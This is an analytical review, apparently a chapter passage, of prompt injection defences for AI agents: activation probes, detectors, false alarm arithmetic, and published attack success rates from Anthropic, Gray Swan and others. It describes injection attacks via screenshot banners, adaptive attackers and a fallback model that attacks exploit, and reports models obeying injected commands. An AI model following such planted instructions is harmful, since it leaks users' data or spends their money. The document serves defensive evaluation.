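
ARGUS steers only when its first probe detects an injection, so it depends on that probe distinguishing commands from other text. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) show in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* how easily the two can be confused.

They placed banners with injected commands on screenshots from Mind2Web, a collection of recorded web tasks, and trained a linear probe on the activations of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They measured the probe's performance by AUROC (also written AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. If two attacks score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless inputs score 0.6 and 0.2, the attack scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

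Against clean screenshots, the probe reached 0.998. The researchers then kept the banner's position, font and colours and changed only what it contained:

| Harmless input | AUROC of the same probe |
|---|---|
| Clean screenshot | 0.998 |
| Banner with no text | 0.990 |
| Banner with an ordinary interface instruction | 0.718 |
| Banner with scrambled letters | 0.489 |

The probe had learned to recognise a banner full of letters and couldn't distinguish a malicious command from gibberish. The result for ordinary interface instructions doesn't rule out some sensitivity to meaning, but it is based on only five harmless phrases and 20 test screens. The researchers never trained a probe on harmless banners, so the activations may contain a better signal than the one this probe found.

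A probe trained only on typed injections scored 0.512 on pictured ones. This is weak evidence against shared features for injected commands, because the typed probes had learned little that could transfer. They ranked harmless text of similar length above typed injections more often than not.

In *SALLIE*, Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026) tested a detector on readable injections from VPI-Bench and on a set of typed attacks that they rendered as images. The detector compares the activations at the end of an input with stored examples and counts how many of the nearest ones are malicious. With Phi-3.5-vision as the underlying model, it caught every visual attack. With Gemma 3, it missed 1 percent of the VPI-Bench attacks and all 140 of the rendered ones. The harmless pictures came from ordinary question-answering benchmarks, so here too the detector may partly have recognised the kind of image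 rather than the injection.

Even with perfectly matched images, a detector has to consider the user's request along with the screenshot to decide what counts as an attack. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) describes how the same words on a page can be an injection under one request and part of the task under another. For example, an agent should click on a newsletter banner if its user asked for the newsletter.

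### Signals of presence and signals of influence

Detecting that a command is present is also different from detecting that the model is about to obey it. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, compared five internal signals on this distinction, using Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma 4 26B. For each model, they collected 2,000 prompts with injected commands and 1,000 harmless prompts. Both sets used the same format, a trusted task followed by outside content. Without that shared format, a detector could score well by recognising the layout of the attack prompts.

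PIShield is a linear probe on the last token of the prompt, trained to separate clean prompts from injected ones. J-lens translates activations into words the model might be about to use, and the researchers searched those words for concepts related to attacks. Attention Tracker measures how far certain attention heads shift away from the user's task. An exposure probe predicts whether an agent has just received an injection. A role probe, adapted from the work on role confusion, measures how much the outside content resembles a system message.

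The researchers then split the attacks by whether the model had obeyed. The table gives the AUROC for each group against the same harmless prompts:

| Signal | Qwen, obeyed | Qwen, not obeyed | Gemma, obeyed | Gemma, not obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
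| J-lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

PIShield is excellent at detecting failed attacks but much worse at detecting successful ones. Gupta and Tembey suggest that blatant commands are easy for the model to recognise and therefore reject, while subtler ones leave a fainter trace and have more influence. Successful attacks matter more to a defender, and Attention Tracker detected them best on both models. Scoring all attacks together hides this difference. On Qwen, PIShield and Attention Tracker have almost the same overall AUROC, 0.793 and 0.794.

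The way the attacks were built may explain part of the pattern. To get more successful attacks, the researchers replaced some failed ones with versions that had an extra line telling the model to treat the command as authoritative. These versions make up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma, so a signal that responds to the extra line would appear to track success. On Qwen they make up only 53 of 800, and the same split between signals appears there, so the extra line can't be the whole explanation.

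All of these prompts were text, so the results may not hold for screenshots.

### Most alarms would be false

Even a detector with impressive scores can be hard to use when attacks are rare. Suppose one screen in 10,000 contains an attack, and a detector catches 95 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of harmless screens. Out of a million screens, 100 contain attacks and the detector catches 95 of them. It also raises 9,999 false alarms on the other 999,900. The share of alarms that are real is

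$$\frac{95}{95 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.94\%$$

so fewer than one alert in a hundred is a real attack. For half the alerts to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500 harmless screens.

AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, so it doesn't show how close a detector comes to this. If the scores of attacks and harmless inputs were normally distributed with the same spread, Attention Tracker's AUROC of 0.949 would correspond to catching about half of the attacks at a 1 percent false alarm rate. Catching 95 percent at that rate would require an AUROC of about 0.998.

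A detector's false alarm rate can also change on new data. Azov and colleagues set their thresholds to keep the false alarm rate at or below 0.1 percent on validation data. On the test pictures, the Phi-3.5 version that caught every visual attack had a false alarm rate of 11 percent.

How much false alarms matter depends on what happens after one. If the agent stops and asks the user, a 1 percent false alarm rate would interrupt about 14 percent of harmless tasks that take 15 screens, assuming that the alarms are independent. AVERT only has the model answer again using an edited view of the screen, which is far less disruptive. But at its false alarm rate of 5.2 percent, the model would act on an edited view at least once in about 55 percent of such tasks.

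## How well the defences of deployed agents work

Most agent users rely on closed models, whose activations only the developer can read. Outsiders therefore need developers to publish results to judge whether internal signals protect such agents better than training, filters and limits on actions. The most useful figures are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model with different safeguards. It gives attack success rates with and without what the company calls prompt injection probes.

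Anthropic has since released newer models, including Fable 5.2 in November. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test, but it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

### What the probes read

In Anthropic's research, "probe" can mean a linear classifier on activations. In 2024, Anthropic used such probes to detect sleeper agents, models trained to misbehave when they meet a trigger, and reported AUROC scores above 0.99. The card for Fable 5.1 doesn't establish whether its prompt injection probes work the same way. It states only that they check what tools return before the model takes its next action, and that they flag anything resembling an injected command. That description would equally fit a separate model that reads the content without access to the agent's activations.

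Anthropic's engineering account of auto mode, a setting that includes the probes, describes a probe that runs on the company's servers and scans files, webpages and other tool outputs before they enter the agent's context. Taken literally, this means the probe finishes before the agent's own model has processed the content as part of the task. But a server could also run the content through a model and read the activations before passing it on. Because it is unclear whether the probe does this, the results below show what an added detector contributes but aren't evidence for or against defences that read activations.

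When the probe finds something suspicious, it adds a warning to distrust the content and return to what the user asked for. A false alarm then does much less harm than it would if the agent stopped. But the warning protects the user only if the model follows it.

### Computer use

Anthropic tested screenshot agents with Shade, an attack tool from the security company Gray Swan that refines its injections over many interactions with models. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, or 2,800 per model. It had been optimised on those same scenarios. In the table, "thinking" means that the model writes out its reasoning before it acts.

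| Model | Attempts that succeed, no probes | Attempts that succeed, with probes | Scenarios with a success, no probes | Scenarios with a success, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, thinking | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Fable 5, thinking | 2.50% | 1.93% | 6 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| Opus 5, thinking | 0.18% | 0.18% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Opus 5, no thinking | 3.57% | 3.29% | 4 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
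| Sonnet 5, thinking | 2.25% | 1.46% | 4 of 14 | 4 of 14 |
| Sonnet 5, no thinking | 4.86% | 1.04% | 7 of 14 | 4 of 14 |

The probes made a large difference only for Sonnet 5 without thinking. The test can't measure their effect on Fable 5.1, because its attack success rate of 0.07 percent represents only two successes. If the probes stopped half of all attacks, one success would be expected, but two or more would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The probes also may not explain the drop for Fable 5 from about 70 successes to 54. Attempts in the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, so a change in one or two scenarios could account for it.

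Thinking did more than the probes for Opus 5, lowering its success rate from 3.57 to 0.18 percent. (Earlier system cards can't be used to check this, since Gray Swan found that the runs labelled "without thinking" for Claude 5 models had used thinking after all.)

A success rate of 0.07 percent can still matter when one attack reaches many agents. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a victim, and the owner of the kettle shop can show one banner to every agent that visits. At two successes in 2,800, a million visits would give about 700 successes. The true number would probably be lower, because a real shop owner couldn't tune the banner on the exact scenario the way Shade did.

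### Why 200 attempts don't add up to certainty

Older models did far worse on this kind of test. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, operating a graphical interface with thinking switched on. A single attack attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6 percent of cases without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

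If every attempt were independent and had the same 17.8 percent chance, the attacker would almost never fail 200 times in a row:

$$1 - (1 - 0.178)^{200} \approx 1 - 10^{-17}$$

Eight attempts would already be enough to reach 79 percent. The real figure is lower because scenarios differ. If scenario $i$ has its own chance $p_i$ per attempt, the share of $n$ scenarios in which at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is, on average,

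$$P_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(1-(1-p_i)^k\Big)$$

A scenario with $p_i = 0$ adds nothing to this sum, however many attempts the attacker makes. The later test had 14 scenarios, and the published percentages match 11 of 14 and 8 of 14, so three scenarios probably withstood all 200 attempts. If so, about 23 percent of attempts in the other 11 succeeded.

The single-attempt rate is therefore most relevant to an attacker who shows one banner to many agents, and the 200-attempt rate to one who keeps trying to break into a particular agent. The safeguards on Opus 4.6 protected about three more scenarios against the second kind of attacker and left eight vulnerable.

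Most of the improvement since then seems to come from the models. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results, reports a single-attempt rate of 0.43 percent for Claude Mythos Preview, about a fortieth of the rate for Opus 4.6. These figures can't separate the effect of training against injections from that of general ability. Progress hasn't been steady, since the later Fable 5 had a rate of 2.50 percent.

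### Coding, and the fallback to an older model

The probes look much better in coding, where an agent reads files and command output. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged on the newer ones. It later trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. These are the success rates by attempt:

| Model | First attacker, no probes | First attacker, with probes | Stronger attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, with probes |
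|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, thinking | 9.26% | 2.05% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Fable 5, thinking | 9.70% | 2.42% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Opus 5, thinking | 2.68% | 0.39% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Opus 5, no thinking | 3.61% | 0.42% | 84.94% | 17.00% |
| Sonnet 5, thinking | 0.30% | 0.09% | 19.47% | 15.76% |
| Sonnet 5, no thinking | 0.15% | 0.20% | 40.30% | 37.51% |

On the Fable and Opus models, the probes cut successful attacks by between 61 and 88 percent. On Sonnet 5, they cut the stronger attacker's successes by only 19 percent with thinking and 7 percent without. Sonnet 5 was also the model that best resisted that attacker without the probes. Perhaps the attacks that get past its training look least like attacks, so the probes miss them too. Similarly, Gupta and Tembey found that, with typed injections, one detector caught failed attacks much more reliably than successful ones. Sonnet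 5 may also be less likely to act on the warnings.

The probes do less to stop an attacker who keeps trying than these percentages suggest. Against Fable 5.1, the stronger version of Shade succeeded at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios without probes and in 36 with them. Anthropic calls this threat model highly permissive, because real attackers don't know the exact deployment and risk detection each time they try. That is a fair point, but the test also favours the defender in one way, since Gray Swan didn't retrain the attacker on the newest models. An attacker trained against Fable 5.1 with its probes on might do better.

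Fable 5.1's coding figures also mostly measure a different model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic runs a classifier that looks for dangerous cybersecurity requests, and when it flags one, the older Opus 4.8 answers in place of Fable 5.1. This fallback is meant to prevent misuse by the user, but injected commands in a coding task often resemble hacking, so they can trigger it as well.

In the first coding test, Opus 4.8 served 95 percent of the requests that got a valid response. Attacks succeeded on 9.77 percent of the requests Opus 4.8 served and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. With the stronger attacker, about 64 percent of requests fell back to Opus 4.8, which implies that nearly nine in ten attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded. No attack succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly.

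Fable 5.1 may be vulnerable even so, because the classifier determines which requests the model answers, and those requests may contain weaker attacks. Still, the results show that a safeguard against one danger can expose an agent to another, and Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

The choice of model matters even without a fallback. In *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheap and fast model, largely matched Anthropic's frontier models in resisting adaptive attackers in coding and computer use, but was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on a separate benchmark from Gray Swan. When developers use Haiku as a helper to a larger coding model, the weaker model may be the one that reads the attacker's text.

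### Auto mode in the browser

Auto mode combines the probes with a classifier that examines each of the agent's actions before it runs and blocks those that look dangerous. The classifier replaces a person who would otherwise approve the actions. When Anthropic described the system, the classifier was a language model, Sonnet 4.6. It judges the resulting action, so it doesn't have to recognise a command in a picture.

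Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat both the probes and the action classifier independently. How much this helps depends on whether they miss the same attacks. Suppose the probes miss 20 percent of attacks and the classifier misses 10 percent. If the misses are unrelated, 2 percent of attacks get through, but if the probes also miss everything the classifier misses, 10 percent do. Both could well miss an instruction that looks like part of the task.

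The browser test has 110 environments, with ten attempts in each. Professional red-teamers' attacks reach the agent through screenshots or through page reads, which supply the page's content as text. Anthropic first generated the attacks against Opus 4.7 and then applied them to newer models:

| Model, thinking | Attempts that succeed, no safeguards | Scenarios with a success, no safeguards | Attempts that succeed, auto mode | Scenarios with a success, auto mode |
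|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 2 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Fable 5 | 6.04% | 18 of 110 | 0.09% | 1 of 110 |

Here too, most of the successful attacks were against the fallback model, Opus 4.8, which took over from Fable 5.1 in 11 percent of attempts but accounted for 20 of the 29 successes. Roughly one in six attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded, compared with fewer than one in a hundred against Fable 5.1 itself.

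Auto mode has the best results of any safeguard in the card, but it is unclear how much the probes contribute, because Anthropic did not test them alone. Although no attack succeeded in the 110 scenarios tested, up to 2.7 percent of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable, at 95 percent confidence.

A model with a perfect score against one set of attacks can also fail against a new set. In July 2026, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack had worked on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. The September test above used different scenarios, and attacks worked in seven of them when no safeguards were used.

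In earlier results, the benefit of safeguards depended heavily on the model they protected. On Opus 4.6, safeguards cut the share of vulnerable browser scenarios from 80.4 to 7.4 percent. On Mythos Preview, only 1 of 148 scenarios was vulnerable without safeguards, so adding them could make little difference. The benefit also depends on how the safeguards are designed. When Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 against an attacker with 100 attempts per environment, its old safeguards lowered the attack success rate only from 8.0 to 7.6 percent, while improved ones lowered it to 1.4 percent.

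### The Gray Swan benchmark

Anthropic chose the tests described so far and ran some of them itself. Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark is external and includes models from other companies. Gray Swan built it with model developers and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The version in the Fable 5.1 card has 37 scenarios in coding, tool use and graphical interfaces. Gray Swan selected its 1,804 attacks from public competitions, choosing those that worked across many models. An attack succeeds if it causes irreversible harm, such as leaking data, deleting files or making an unintended payment.

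The table gives the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once in a given number of attempts:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from a company other than Anthropic, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an attack success rate of 9.2 percent after 15 attempts, and most others fell between 24 and 53 percent. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without any safeguards specific to prompt injection, so the probes did not contribute to their low rates. This is the strongest evidence that a model can resist most known attacks without a detector.

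Anthropic reports no results for models that the competitions targeted, because attackers often tailored their attacks to those models, so they typically do worse on the benchmark. The published rates therefore measure resistance to attacks made for other models. Gray Swan also keeps adding attacks to the benchmark. In July, The Decoder reported Opus 5's rate after 15 attempts as 2.0 percent. The card for Fable 5.1 gives it as 4.8 percent on the enlarged set, this time with the fallback included.

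Most successful attacks on Fable 5.1 were in graphical interfaces, where the success rate after 15 attempts was 4.1 percent, compared with 0.3 percent in coding and zero in tool use. Pogorelec reports the same weakness for Haiku 5.5. The evidence for Fable 5.1 is thin, however, because Anthropic's breakdown of the fallback lists only five successful attacks in 7,124 runs.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI also publishes scores for prompt injection, but they are harder to interpret. Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, quotes them from the model's system card: 97.1 percent for GPT-5.2-Thinking, 99.8 for GPT-5.4-Thinking and 96.3 for GPT-5.5. If the remainder is the failure rate, it rose from 0.2 to 3.7 percent between the last two models. Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI doesn't explain what it measured and that 99.8 percent is too high for a realistic test. The objection is a good one, since Chen and colleagues'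 adaptive attack got an exact tool call from GPT-5.5 in 47 percent of cases.

None of these scores separates the effect of a model's training from that of the safeguards around it. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

Gray Swan's result for Google's Gemini has a similar limitation. Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tests other companies' models through their public services, which may include additional safeguards. The 9.2 percent figure could therefore describe the model alone or the model with those safeguards. The comparison shows which service resisted the attacks better, but not which defence was responsible.

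### Defences outside the model

A developer who rents a closed model has to add any further protection outside it. SnapGuard, the detector by Du and colleagues, does this by examining the screenshot. Such a detector can work with any agent, and an attacker who has studied only the agent's model won't know how the detector behaves. But it can't observe whether the model is about to follow an injected instruction, the distinction that mattered most in Gupta and Tembey's results. It also needs the screenshot at the size the agent receives, because shrinking an image can change which words a model reads.

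Other limits take effect even when every detector fails. Willison (2026) argues that the only safe way to run a coding agent that might attract an attacker is in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted network access and no passwords or keys within reach. In the incident behind this advice, the attack worked through the environment in which the agent ran. It was not a classic injection, because the model never followed instructions from the website. A detector that searches for commands would have found nothing, but a sandbox limits the harm from both kinds of attack.

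A shopping agent can't be cut off from the internet in the same way, but its user can keep files and saved passwords out of its reach and require confirmation before it pays. With those limits, the newsletter banner might lead to an unwanted subscription but couldn't expose the user's bank details. The limits would do little against Qian and Kang's altered product photos, which led agents to buy a more expensive item. The user asked the agent to buy something, so a check on its actions may not flag the purchase.

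### Which results isolate the visual channel

None of the published figures isolates the effect of visual input. The computer-use tests come closest because the agent works through a graphical interface, but they also differ from the coding tests in their scenarios, tools and attacks. In addition, Opus 4.8 answers in place of Fable 5.1 for 95 percent of requests in the first coding test, compared with 10 percent in computer use.

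Whether coding or graphical environments are more vulnerable depends on the model. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attacks in a coding environment, but attacks succeeded in most graphical environments. Fable 5.1, with its fallback, had far more successful attacks in coding. The probes' weaker effect in computer use might mean that they detect commands in images less well than typed ones, as a linear probe trained on text would. It might equally reflect the low attack success rates without the probes and the small number of scenarios.

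Anthropic could use the browser test to find out. The test's attacks arrive through both screenshots and page reads, and Anthropic reports the two together. It could instead deliver each command once through each channel, in the same environment, with the probes on and off. To learn whether activations add anything, it would then have to compare a probe that reads them with a classifier that receives only the screenshot or its extracted text, with both set to the same false alarm rate. None of the tables on injection in the Fable 5.1 card gives a false alarm rate.
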